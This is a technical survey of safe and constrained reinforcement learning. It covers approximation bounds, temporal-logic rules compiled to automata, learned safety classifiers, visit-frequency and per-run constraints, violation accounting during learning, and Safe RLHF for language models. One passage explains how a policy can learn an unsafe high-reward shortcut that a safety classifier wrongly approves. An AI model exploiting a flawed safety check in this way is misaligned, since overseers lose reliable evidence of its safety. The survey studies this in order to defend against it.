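A polynomial running time can still be far too long. Consider a modest problem with 20 steps, 100 states, 4 actions, costs and rewards between 0 and 1, and an ε of 0.1. Leaving out constant factors, the proven bounds give the following numbers of operations:

| Method | One constraint | Two constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded totals | 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Value demands | 5 × 10²² | Not applicable |
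| Artificial budgets | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about two months for artificial budgets with one constraint, and about a billion billion years with two. A chance constraint requires even more states, because each state includes a rounded total. These are worst-case upper limits, and a real problem may take much less time, for example if each action can lead to only a few next states. Still, it seems fair to read the results for artificial budgets as proof that efficient approximation is possible in principle, rather than as a practical method.

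The number of constraints appears in the exponent of the running time, and this is probably unavoidable. McMahan shows that if the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that nearly meets them is NP-hard. The proof uses a network in which the agent must visit every point exactly once, with one constraint per point. Randomised policies under expected-total limits are again an exception, because the linear program can handle many limits. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2025), a dissertation that brings these algorithms together and extends the framework to several agents, refers to an arbitrary number of constraints. For the running time to be polynomial, this has to mean any fixed number.

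Worst-case results may be too pessimistic for the problems engineers face. McMahan and Zhu suggest studying average cases, or cases in which small random changes to the costs remove the coincidences that make the problem hardest. They also leave open how an agent could learn a feasible policy without breaking the constraint while it learns.

For very large state spaces, McMahan expects the only practical approach will be to train a function that proposes the artificial budgets. In a test on knapsack problems, the trained function was faster than both the 2025 algorithm and a textbook approximation scheme, and all three methods found policies with high values. The trained function had the worst budget violations, while the 2025 algorithm almost never exceeded the budget and the textbook scheme never did.

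## What if safety depends on the order of events rather than on a sum of costs?

Suppose a household robot must follow the rule "after touching the chemical, do not enter the kitchen until you have washed". Whether entering the kitchen is dangerous depends on what the robot did earlier, even if it is in the same place and takes the same action. A cost that depends only on the current state and action therefore can't express the rule. Adding up such costs over the run doesn't help. If touching the chemical and entering the kitchen each cost 1 and the budget is 1, the robot can't visit the kitchen first and touch the chemical afterwards, although the rule allows it.

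A constraint is history-dependent, or non-Markovian, if earlier events determine whether the current step breaks it. A hard limit on the total cost is a simple case, because the running total is all the agent needs to remember. For the kitchen rule, the robot needs to remember only whether it has touched the chemical since it last washed. A designer can write such a rule as a formula and derive from it what the agent must remember, or train a neural network to recognise unsafe runs from examples.

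### From a sentence to an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually", and a U b means that a stays true until b becomes true. A first attempt at the kitchen rule is

G(chemical → (¬kitchen U wash)),

where → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". This is too strict, because U requires the wash to happen at some point. A robot that touches the chemical, never washes and never enters the kitchen would break the formula. The intended rule needs an alternative for that case, with ∨ for "or":

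G(chemical → ((¬kitchen U wash) ∨ G ¬kitchen)).

A robot can break this second formula only at a definite moment, when it walks into the kitchen contaminated. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, call a rule a safety property if every violation has a "bad prefix", a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. The property is regular if a finite automaton can recognise all the bad prefixes. An automaton of this kind has a fixed number of states and moves between them as events occur. The kitchen rule needs three:

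| Current state | Touch the chemical | Wash | Enter the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Contaminated | Clean | Clean |
| Contaminated | Contaminated | Clean | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Other events leave the state unchanged. The designer then builds a combined model, the product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an ordinary state and an automaton state. If the robot moves from s to s′, the automaton moves to the state q′ that the table gives for the event in s′. The transition probabilities stay the same:

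P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a).

A run breaks the rule exactly when it reaches a pair with q = "broken", so the constraint becomes

P(the run ever reaches a "broken" state) ≤ δ.

This is a reachability limit with the same form as the joint chance constraint on entering unsafe states. For runs of fixed length, the designer can therefore count only the first violation and solve a linear program over the combined states.

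The two-round example can have a similar rule that after a costly round, the agent must not play "fast" until it has played "slow". No limit on the total cost can replace this rule, because an agent that plays "fast" twice with one costly round has a total cost of 1 whichever round is costly, but breaks the rule only if it is the first. An agent that must never break the rule follows the cautious policy and earns 5. If it may break the rule in 10% of runs, it plays "fast" after a costly first round with probability 0.2 and earns 5.2. With the same 10% allowance, it could earn 5.4 when only a total cost above 1 counted as a failure. The new rule is stricter because playing "fast" again after a costly first round breaks it even if the second round has no cost.

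### The price in states

The number of states in the combined model is at most the number in the ordinary model times the number in the automaton. The kitchen rule's automaton has three states, so on a grid of 625 squares the combined model has at most 1,875. Calculating the probability of reaching a "broken" state takes time polynomial in the size of the combined model.

Rules that involve counting need larger automata. Goodall and Belardinelli tested two rules in the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers with a limited supply of oxygen. The first rule requires the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. Its automaton has five states. The second rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Its automaton has 31 states because it has to count the steps.

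Enforcing several rules together can multiply the number of states again. Both Seaquest rules together could take up to 155 states. If a robot handles 20 chemicals and each needs a different wash, the automaton has to distinguish 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of contamination.

### Enforcing the rule during training

Goodall and Belardinelli train two policies on the combined model. The task policy earns reward, and the backup policy makes breaking the rule as unlikely as possible. When the task policy proposes an action, the software estimates the probability that the run will ever break the rule if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. The agent takes the action only if this probability is below the threshold for that step. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The thresholds add up to at most δ over the run.

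They claim that this keeps the total risk within δ if the backup policy alone would do so from the start. This condition seems too weak, because the starting risk can add to the thresholds. Suppose δ is 10% and a run has three steps, each with a threshold of 3.3%. The first step has an unavoidable risk of 9%, and the task policy then takes two optional risks of 3% each. Both optional risks pass the check, but 14% of runs break the rule. The guarantee holds if the starting risk and the thresholds together are at most δ.

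The check works from the first training run if the transition probabilities are known. Otherwise, the agent has to estimate the risks, and the check becomes reliable only after enough data. In four small simulated tasks with known probabilities, the method got higher returns than ProbShield (26.3 versus 19.0 on one task), which divides the allowed risk among the possible next states, much as McMahan's artificial budgets do. ProbShield can represent the best policy under the overall limit, but it has to search a more complicated set of actions.

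*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses automata to generate costs for Lagrangian training. Each violation adds a cost that reflects the rule's importance. Because the agent's state includes the automaton's state, these costs again depend only on the current state and action. But the constraint limits the average discounted cost, not the share of runs that break a rule.

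In one test, a robot moved among coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until green". Two versions of the method had wall-collision rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for unconstrained training and 6.0% for ordinary Lagrangian training. With only three training runs per method, these differences could easily be due to chance, and wall collisions don't measure how well the robot followed the zone rules.

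### Rules about the endless future

A rule for a household robot may have to hold indefinitely, which causes a problem if the robot has to learn the transition probabilities. Ideally, a learning algorithm would, with high confidence, find a policy whose probability of satisfying a formula is nearly the best possible. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that no algorithm can guarantee this with an amount of data that depends only on the formula, the numbers of states and actions, and the desired accuracy and confidence, unless some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies the formula.

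Their argument uses two environments that differ only in which of two actions is the good one. Both actions usually leave the agent where it is, but with a small probability p, the good action leads permanently to a good state and the other leads permanently to a bad one. Until the agent has seen one of these rare transitions, it can only guess which action is good. Their lower bound on the number of samples needed for 90% confidence is about 1,600 if p is one in 1,000, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no fixed number of samples is enough. "Never reach the bad state" is just as hard to learn as "eventually reach the good state".

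In a run of H steps, the wrong action leads to the bad state with probability at most Hp. If p is so small that the agent never observes the transition, the mistake does little harm. A designer can therefore make the kitchen rule learnable by applying it to a fixed period, such as one day, but the guarantee then covers only that period.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) proves that a polynomial amount of data is enough if the designer knows the recurrence time in advance. This is roughly how long a run needs to settle into a group of states that it never leaves and visit each of them twice. The paper also derives a bound on this time from the smallest positive transition probability, but the bound can be too large to use. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and an allowed error of 0.1, it is about 600 billion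 steps.

The closest result for constraints comes from Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*. One of their problems is to reach a goal with the highest possible probability while limiting the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. If the agent can sample any action in a simulator, the number of samples it needs per state and action is of the order of

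B/ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the allowed error, in both the objective and the constraint, and B is a bound on the expected time until a run settles into its permanent behaviour. In the two environments of Yang and colleagues, B is about 1/p, so the designer still has to know roughly how rare the decisive events are. If the requirement is that something must keep happening forever, such as returning to a charging station, the agent needs a further 1/p samples, where p is a lower bound on certain transition probabilities. Wagner and colleagues prove that this extra term is unavoidable.

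They also show that endless runs affect how a policy should randomise. In one example, an agent can wait forever or leave, and leaving leads to the goal or to danger with equal probability. If at most 10% of runs may end in danger, the agent should leave in exactly 20% of them. But if it leaves with the same positive probability at every step, it will eventually leave in practically every run. It therefore has to choose randomly, before the run begins, whether to leave or wait forever.

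A designer can also change the formula's meaning so that later events count less. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) does this, which makes learning possible without extra knowledge of the environment. However, the best policy may need unlimited memory unless all the operators have the same discount factor. Discounting the formula also has the same drawback for safety as discounting costs.

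### Learning the rule from labelled runs

A person may be able to recognise an unsafe run without being able to write down the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) trains a neural network on runs labelled "safe" or "unsafe". At each step, the network updates a summary of the history and outputs a probability that the step is safe. The product of these probabilities is the predicted probability that the whole run is safe, so one very low value is enough to mark the run as unsafe. The policy receives the summary together with the ordinary state, so the summary serves the same purpose as the automaton's state.

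The constraint requires the average predicted probability of a safe run to be at least 90%. Low and Kumar replace the product with a sum of logarithms to get a signal for every step, and require the average of this sum to be at least log 0.9. Any policy that meets this condition also meets the original one, but the new condition can be much stricter. Suppose the network gives 95% of runs a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0.001. The average probability is about 95%, so the policy meets the original condition, but it fails the new one because the average of the logarithms is only about log 0.71.

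They tested the method on nine simulated tasks. The hidden rules included a limit on a walking robot's average speed over the last 50 steps and a ban on spending more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. For each task, they took about 400,000 runs from an unconstrained agent's training, and a script labelled them according to the hidden rule. The network classified 97% to 99% of runs correctly.

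Low and Kumar then checked the trained policies against the true rule, using 100 test runs for each of ten training runs. They report that the method learned safe policies that still earned good returns. A version whose policy didn't receive the summary of the history did worse on three tasks but did reasonably well on most of the others. A version without the stricter logarithmic condition missed the 90% target on every task.

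### When the classifier is wrong

The constraint applies to the classifier's predictions, so its errors weaken any guarantee about the true rule. For example, if the classifier approves 90% of a policy's runs and classifies 98% of all the runs correctly, then at least 88% of the runs are safe.

This calculation requires the classifier to be accurate on the new policy's runs, but its accuracy is usually measured on older ones. Suppose 1% of the old runs contain an unsafe shortcut that the classifier wrongly approves. The classifier can still be 99% accurate on those old runs. But if the shortcut brings a high reward, the new policy may learn to take it every time, and the classifier would then approve every run even though all of them are unsafe.

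In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) state that the network's predictions must be a good substitute for the true rule on the runs that the current policy produces. Their method therefore keeps collecting labels during training, prioritizing runs where the network's estimates are uncertain. It learns the probability that a run has not yet broken the rule, and attributes each drop in this probability to the step where it occurs. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45 in one step, that step receives a factor of 0.5. On 12 simulated tasks, the method needed far fewer labels than another method that was also given neither the costs nor the budget.

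The method assumes that a violation is permanent. This is true of the kitchen rule, but not of a limit on the final total, because later credits can bring the total back within budget. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) also learns from people's judgements of whole runs or segments, but it classifies each state as safe or unsafe, so it could learn the kitchen rule only if the state already recorded whether the robot was contaminated.

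### Rules stated in words

A designer may prefer to state the rule in plain language. In *From Text to Trajectory* (2024), Dong, Zhu and colleagues train one network to represent sentences and another to represent runs. Training moves the representation of a run closer to those of the rules it breaks and away from those of other rules. If the representations of a run and a rule are similar enough, the system reports a violation and assigns a cost of 1. Another component assigns smaller costs to earlier steps that make a violation more likely.

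The experiments used more than 200 rules of four kinds. Some limit how often the agent may touch something, some concern the order of events, some require the agent to keep a distance from a hazard, and some involve arithmetic, such as losing 3 health points for each step on lava. For the training data, an agent moved at random through the environment, and a program described its runs using sentence templates. Dong and colleagues then trained policies to collect objects on a 12 × 12 grid and to steer a robot to a goal. A run ended as soon as the agent broke its rule.

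The table gives the share of runs that broke the rule. With exact costs, a hand-written program checked each rule and gave a cost only at the moment it was broken. FOCOPS is another algorithm for constrained training.

| Task | Training algorithm | Exact costs | Learned costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% |
| Grid | PID Lagrangian | 40% | 28% |
| Grid | FOCOPS | 58% | 48% |
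| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 19% |
| Robot | PID Lagrangian | 35% | 11% |
| Robot | FOCOPS | 41% | 10% |

Without any constraint, the agent broke the rule in 88% of runs on the grid and 32% on the robot task. The learned costs reduced violations in every comparison without lowering the return. Their advantage comes largely from the smaller costs, which serve as earlier warnings. When Dong and colleagues removed these smaller costs, violations increased in five of the six cases. In the sixth, violations fell slightly, but the return fell by about half.

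The warnings also discourage actions that the rule allows. For the rule "After you touch lava, don't step on grass", the system assigns a cost to touching lava, even though that alone doesn't break the rule. This may help with training, but the agent is no longer solving exactly the problem that the rule describes.

The classifier detected 98.2% of violations and classified 98% of all cases correctly, but only 81% of the violations it reported were real. These figures imply that about 8% of the test cases were violations, so a classifier that never reported one would have been right about 92% of the time. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate violations and that the classifier becomes slightly less accurate on very long runs. Since the sentences came from templates, the experiments don't show how well the classifier would understand rules that people phrase in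 their own way.

Language models can instead translate a sentence into a formula, which people can inspect and software can turn into an automaton. In *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) add an automatic check of the formula against a set of safety constraints. If the formula fails, another language model interprets the counterexample and guides a new attempt. A formula that passes may still not match what the person meant.

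*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) instead learns the formula by asking questions that distinguish between the remaining candidates. For the kitchen rule, a useful question would be whether the robot may touch the chemical and never wash if it stays out of the kitchen. The first formula above forbids this and the second allows it, so the answer would show which one the person intended.

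## Can a constraint cover more than one run?

Some limits apply across many runs. A charging station has room for a certain number of vehicles, whichever vehicles they are, and a motor wears out after a certain amount of use, however many training episodes that takes. A designer can therefore limit how often an agent visits each state, or set one budget for all training episodes.

### Limits on visit frequencies

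The occupancy measure x(s, a) gives the frequency of each state and action, so a designer can put limits on its entries. If a robot should spend at least 20% of its time charging, the constraint is

Σ x(charger, a) ≥ 0.2,

where the sum covers the actions available at the charger. This is linear in x, so it adds only one inequality to the linear program for the expected total cost. In the two-round example, the agent might have to play "slow" in at least 25% of all rounds. It can then play "fast" at most 1.5 times per run on average, which gives a value of 5.

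Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give every state its own floor and ceiling:

ρ_min(s) ≤ ρ(s) ≤ ρ_max(s), with ρ(s) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

The density ρ(s) is the frequency of state s divided by 1 − γ. In one example from Qin and colleagues, electric vehicles drive through Manhattan and must keep enough charge, while a ceiling limits the density of vehicles at each charging station. A designer could instead write each ceiling as a limit on an expected total, with a cost of 1 per visit. They point out that this requires a separate cost function for every state, and infinitely many if the states are continuous.

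The algorithm gives the agent a bonus for visiting states whose density is below its floor and a penalty for visiting states whose density is above its ceiling. After each round of training, it measures the new densities and adjusts the bonuses and penalties, so early policies can break the limits. Even with the right bonuses and penalties, several policies can tie for best, as with the Lagrange multiplier for total cost, and some of them may break the limits.

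A density ceiling limits average crowding, but a station can still fill up. Suppose 100 vehicles each spend 5% of their time at a station with eight chargers. On average five vehicles are there, but if they move independently, more than eight are there about 6% of the time. If they all prefer to charge at noon, the crowding is much worse. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (2015) addresses such peaks by limiting the expected share of agents in each state at every time step. Ordinary backward induction then fails, because the right action in one state depends on how many agents arrive from the others.

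Steady-state constraints limit the proportion of time that an agent spends in each state if it runs indefinitely. In *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, Atia and Beckus (2020) give a linear program for these constraints that works even if the agent can end up in separate parts of the model that it never leaves. Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications*, combine such limits with temporal-logic rules. For example, a robot might have to keep returning to its charger while spending at most 10% of its time in a corridor. They look for deterministic policies, which requires an integer linear program, generally much harder to solve than a linear program.

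A constraint on frequency doesn't control timing. A robot that charges for 20 hours and then works for 80 meets the 20% minimum for charging time, but the schedule won't work if its battery lasts eight hours.

More general constraints limit a convex function of the occupancy measure, such as the distance between the time a service spends in each district and a target. If two occupancy measures satisfy a convex constraint, so does any mixture of them, which keeps the problem tractable. Suppose instead that a van serving two districts must spend 90% of its time in one of them, no matter which. This constraint is not convex, because an equal mixture of the two options spends only half the time in each district.

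Fairness requirements are often linear. *Broximal Gradient Descent* (2026) writes safety and fairness as linear inequalities on the occupancy measure, though its tests include no safety inequalities. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) uses a non-linear constraint to keep the agent's behaviour close to a reference policy's. It identifies estimating the occupancy measure as the main bottleneck when states and actions are continuous.

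### When every run fails but the average passes

Suppose a repair service must spend at least 40% of its time in each of two districts. Every morning it flips a coin and spends the whole day in one of them. Each district gets 50% of the time on average, so the policy satisfies the constraint in expectation, but every day one of the districts gets no service. Over 100 days, there is about a 96% chance that both districts get at least 40%. Fairness over many days may be enough for routine repairs, but not for ambulances.

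The two-round example has the same problem. The agent can average 25% "slow" rounds by playing "fast, slow" in half of its runs and "fast, fast" in the other half. If every run had to meet the 25% floor, each would need at least one "slow", and the best value would fall from 5 to 4.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study this difference for objectives rather than constraints. The usual method averages the visit frequencies over runs and then applies a function F to the result. If the designer cares about each run, F should apply to the frequencies of each run first. The order makes no difference when F is linear, but for a convex F,

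F(average frequencies) ≤ average of F(frequencies in each run).

For the repair service, let F be the total shortfall below the 40% floors. F is 0 for the average frequencies but 0.4 on every day. Mutti and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the wrong version shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n when the designer judges n runs together. This loss can therefore be largest when only one run counts, as when a robot trained in simulation gets a single attempt in the real world.

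They compared the two versions on three very small problems, with 1,000 runs each. In one problem, the agent had six steps to spread evenly over three states. The best policy for a single run chose actions based on the states already visited, and it succeeded every time. The best policy for the average over runs chose at random in every state and sometimes spread its visits unevenly.

Mutti and colleagues give the agent this memory by adding the whole history to the state, so the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run. The agent often doesn't need the whole history, because F depends only on how many times it visited each state. A run of six steps over three states has 729 possible sequences but only 28 possible sets of visit counts.

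### Long-run averages in every run

Operations researchers drew a similar distinction for costs much earlier. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (Ross and Varadarajan, 1989) requires the long-run average cost to be below the limit with probability one, not just in expectation.

Suppose a robot can work in a room where each step costs 1 or in another where steps are free, and the limit on the average cost is 0.5. If it chooses a room by flipping a coin and stays there, it meets the limit in expectation, but half its runs cost 1 per step forever. A sample-path constraint rules out this policy. The robot could instead change rooms with probability 1/1,000 at each step. With probability one, it would then spend half its time in each room in the long run, and it would lose little time moving between them.

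That policy is stationary. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* proves that nearly optimal stationary policies exist for sample-path constraints if the agent can get from any state to any other and some policy meets the limit. Such policies need not exist in general when the limit is on the expected average. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* extends the existence result to models in which the agent can get stuck in one part of the state space.

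Sample-path constraints also avoid the conflict between the original plan and later decisions, according to *On constrained Markov decision processes*. But they can be impossible to meet. In the earlier example with a 12.5% limit on time in bad states, half of all runs spend 20% of their time there whatever the agent does, so no policy satisfies the sample-path version of the limit.

The guarantee also applies only in the limit of infinitely many steps. A run can have a cost of 1 at each of its first million steps and still have a long-run average cost of zero.

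### One budget for all of training

Training consists of a finite number of runs, and their total cost can matter more than the cost of any one run. In *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020) set a budget B for the total cost of all K episodes. This knapsack constraint, like a limit on the average cost, suits fuel, money or wear.

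Their algorithm aims for an expected cost of at most (1 − ε)B/K per episode, where ε is a safety margin for errors in what the agent has learned. They assume that the agent can skip an episode, with no reward and no cost. The agent can then always meet the tighter limit by following the best policy with probability 1 − ε and skipping the episode otherwise.

Suppose the agent plays the two-round example 10,000 times with a total budget of 7,500. An equal share of 0.75 per episode allows a value of 5. With a 4% margin, the agent aims for 0.72 and earns 4.88. The expected total is then 7,200, and chance alone gives the actual total a standard deviation of only about 65. Most of the margin is there because the agent has to learn the model as it goes.

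Brantley and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its total budget for K episodes and the average reward it loses per episode tends to zero, provided the budget exceeds a certain multiple of √K. With 30 steps per episode, 100 states and 4 actions, that multiple is about a million, even before including logarithms and an unspecified constant. The theorem therefore applies to a budget that actually restricts the agent only if training lasts at least about a billion episodes. In two small grid worlds, the algorithm did much better than the theorem guarantees. It needed far fewer episodes than earlier methods and consumed less in total.

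An agent can use a total budget very unevenly. In the two-round example, it could always play "fast" in the first 7,500 runs and always "slow" in the rest. This gives the same expected total cost and the same average reward as an equal split, but about 1,875 runs have a cost of 2. For a motor this makes no difference, but it matters if each run is a different patient.

### How violations cancel out

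More often, researchers set a limit for each episode, allow the agent to break it while learning, and add up the violations. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways to do this:

signed violation = Σ (C(πₖ) − B)

positive violation = Σ max(0, C(πₖ) − B)

Here πₖ is the policy in episode k, C(πₖ) is its expected total cost, B is now the limit for one episode, and the sums cover all K episodes.

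Suppose the limit is 1, and the agent alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 2 and one with an expected cost of 0. The expected cost is 1 above the limit in half of the episodes and 1 below it in the others. After 1,000 episodes, the signed violation is 0, even though 500 episodes exceeded the limit. The positive violation is 500.

Lagrangian training can behave like this. In the two-round example with a limit of 0.75, it settled into a cycle of about three always-fast policies for every always-slow one. Each fast policy exceeds the limit by 0.25 and each slow one is 0.75 below it, so the signed violations sum to zero over a cycle. The fast policies earn 1 more than the best feasible policy and the slow ones earn 3 less, so the reward differences also cancel. Both totals are the same as they would be for perfect learning, even though three quarters of the policies break the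 limit.

*Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (2026) separates such long-term constraints, which allow temporary violations, from hard budgets. The signed sum is reasonable when later savings make up for earlier overspending, as with money. In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024), Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving too cautiously in the next episode.

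### Algorithms that limit the positive violation

Efroni and colleagues proved that the total positive violation over K episodes grows no faster than about √K if the agent solves a linear program before every episode, using optimistic estimates for actions it has rarely tried. The average violation per episode therefore tends to zero. They could bound only the signed sum for faster Lagrangian methods. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) achieved a √K bound on positive violation with a Lagrangian method, but the method first repeats a fixed policy for many episodes and requires a lot of computation.

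*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient method that adds a bonus for random actions and a penalty on large multipliers. In the two-round example, the bonus would make the agent shift from "fast" to "slow" gradually as the multiplier rises, instead of all at once, so training could settle on a mixture. In simulations with five states, ordinary Lagrangian training kept breaking the limit, while the new method's oscillations died down.

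Müller and colleagues prove a rate of only K^0.93. If the positive violation is at most V, at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. Ignoring constant factors, with a million episodes and ε = 0.1, a bound of √K allows at most 10,000 such episodes, or 1%. A bound of K^0.93 allows 3.8 million, which is more than the total, so it is uninformative for this number of episodes. Müller and colleagues note that their method does better in practice than the theory suggests, although they chose the settings for their simulations by experiment.

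Stradi and colleagues reached √K with an efficient method that switches each multiplier between zero and a fixed high value. To set that value, the designer must know the largest margin by which any policy can meet the limits.

In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026), the agent starts with a stricter limit and relaxes it as it learns, so the positive violation hardly grows with the number of episodes, K. The agent doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance, but the range of the multipliers again depends on the size of the margin. The method also gives up more reward. Its bound on the total loss grows as K^(5/6), which is 100 times √K for a million episodes, ignoring constants.

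Zuo and colleagues motivate the positive measure with examples such as automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations can do irreversible harm. But the positive total can be small even when a few violations are severe. One episode that exceeds the limit by 10 adds as much to the total as 1,000 episodes that exceed it by 0.01.

Other work extends these bounds to less predictable environments. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) proves a √K bound on the positive violation when an adversary may change the objective between episodes. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) also covers adversaries that can change the constraints, but in that case it bounds only the signed violation.

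*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) measured the positive violation in tests on a quadrotor and a building's control system. On the quadrotor, its method settled within 1,000 episodes. The competition took about 10,000, and more than half of its violation occurred before it settled.

### No violation while learning

If training takes place in a simulator, only the final policy may need to meet the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that finding a policy that meets the limit exactly takes more data than finding one that violates it slightly. The bound on the number of episodes grows by a factor of H²/ζ², where H is the number of steps and ζ measures how much room the constraints leave. With 10 steps and ζ = 0.5, the bound is 400 times as large.

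To avoid violations during training as well, the agent needs some prior knowledge, such as a safe policy to start from. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, build on a method that mixes this baseline with a policy the agent wants to try. Let β be an upper bound on the baseline's expected cost and w an upper bound on the new policy's. If w is above the limit B, the agent uses the baseline with probability

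(w − B)/(w − β),

and the new policy otherwise. The expected cost of the mixture is then at most B.

In the two-round example with a limit of 0.75, the baseline could be "slow" twice, which costs 0. At first the agent knows only that "fast" twice can't cost more than 2, so it tries this in 37.5% of episodes. As it learns that the expected cost is 1, the share rises to 75%, which gives the optimal value of 5.

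Progress is slow if the baseline is barely safe. Let d be the baseline's known margin below the limit and ρ the largest margin that any policy can achieve. Zuo and Stradi use the baseline to find a safer policy, with a margin of at least ρ/2, which then becomes the new baseline. This reduces the bound on the lost reward from about √K/d to √K/ρ + 1/(dρ), and they prove that no safe algorithm can do much better. For K = 1,000,000 episodes, d = 0.01 and ρ = 1, the bound falls from 100,000 to 1,100, ignoring other factors.

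The following table compares the guarantees for learning in an unknown environment, leaving out factors other than K:

| Method | Lost reward | Positive violation | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues (linear programs) | √K | √K | Some policy meets the limits |
| Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | Some policy is strictly within the limits |
| Stradi and colleagues | √K | √K | The designer knows the largest margin |
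| Zuo and colleagues | K^(5/6) | Nearly constant | Some policy is strictly within the limits |
| Zuo and Stradi | √K | 0 | The agent knows a safe policy and its margin |

Even zero violation refers only to the expected cost of each episode, which averages over the choice between the baseline and the new policy. When the agent first tries "fast" in the example, it is still unclear whether that policy costs 1 or 2 on average. If it cost 2, all the episodes that used it would be far over the limit, and only the chance of getting the baseline would keep the average at 0.75. In a medical trial run this way, the patients who received the new policy would bear its whole risk.

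## What do these constraints guarantee when a language model is trained?

When developers fine-tune a language model under a global constraint, they usually limit the average harm score, over prompts and responses, that another neural network produces. Since 2023, researchers have proposed stricter limits, for example on every response or on the worst ones. All of these limits still depend on how well the score measures harm.

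### From prompts to runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the CMDP, the prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the next state is the text so far with the new token added. A run ends when the response is complete.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model (the policy) to earn high scores from the reward model. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the version from before this stage. To add a safety constraint, developers train a second model, the cost model, to score harm. Both models usually score the finished response, so a run's total cost is that response's harm score.

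When a language model chooses a token, that token is always the one added to the text. The only randomness comes from the choice of prompt and the model's own sampling, so no outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind hitting a drone, can push a careful policy over its limit. The model can also refuse to answer, much as the agent in the two-round example can always play "slow". A hard limit therefore looks more achievable for a single response than for a drone. In a long conversation, however, the user's replies are unpredictable, and a late refusal can't undo harmful text the model has already written.

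### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first widely known method of this kind. Annotators labelled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The cost model was trained on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

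The original goal was a score of at most 0 for every response to every prompt. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where C(x, y) is the harm score of response y to prompt x, and d is a margin that the developer chooses. This is an ordinary limit on expected total cost, and training enforces it with a Lagrange multiplier λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to multimodal models, gives the update as

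ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α λₖ J,

where α is a step size and J is the average cost relative to the limit, estimated with a moving average. Because the update applies to the logarithm of the multiplier, λ always stays positive.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that is small by current standards. They collected labels and trained the model in three rounds. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still led to harmful responses. According to their annotators, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful than the original.

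Separating helpfulness from harm contributed to this result. Dai and colleagues also had annotators give a single overall preference for the first-round responses, and training on those preferences improved harmlessness much less. They also tried seven fixed weights on the harm score in place of the multiplier, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) has since returned to a fixed penalty.

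### How harmless responses offset harmful ones

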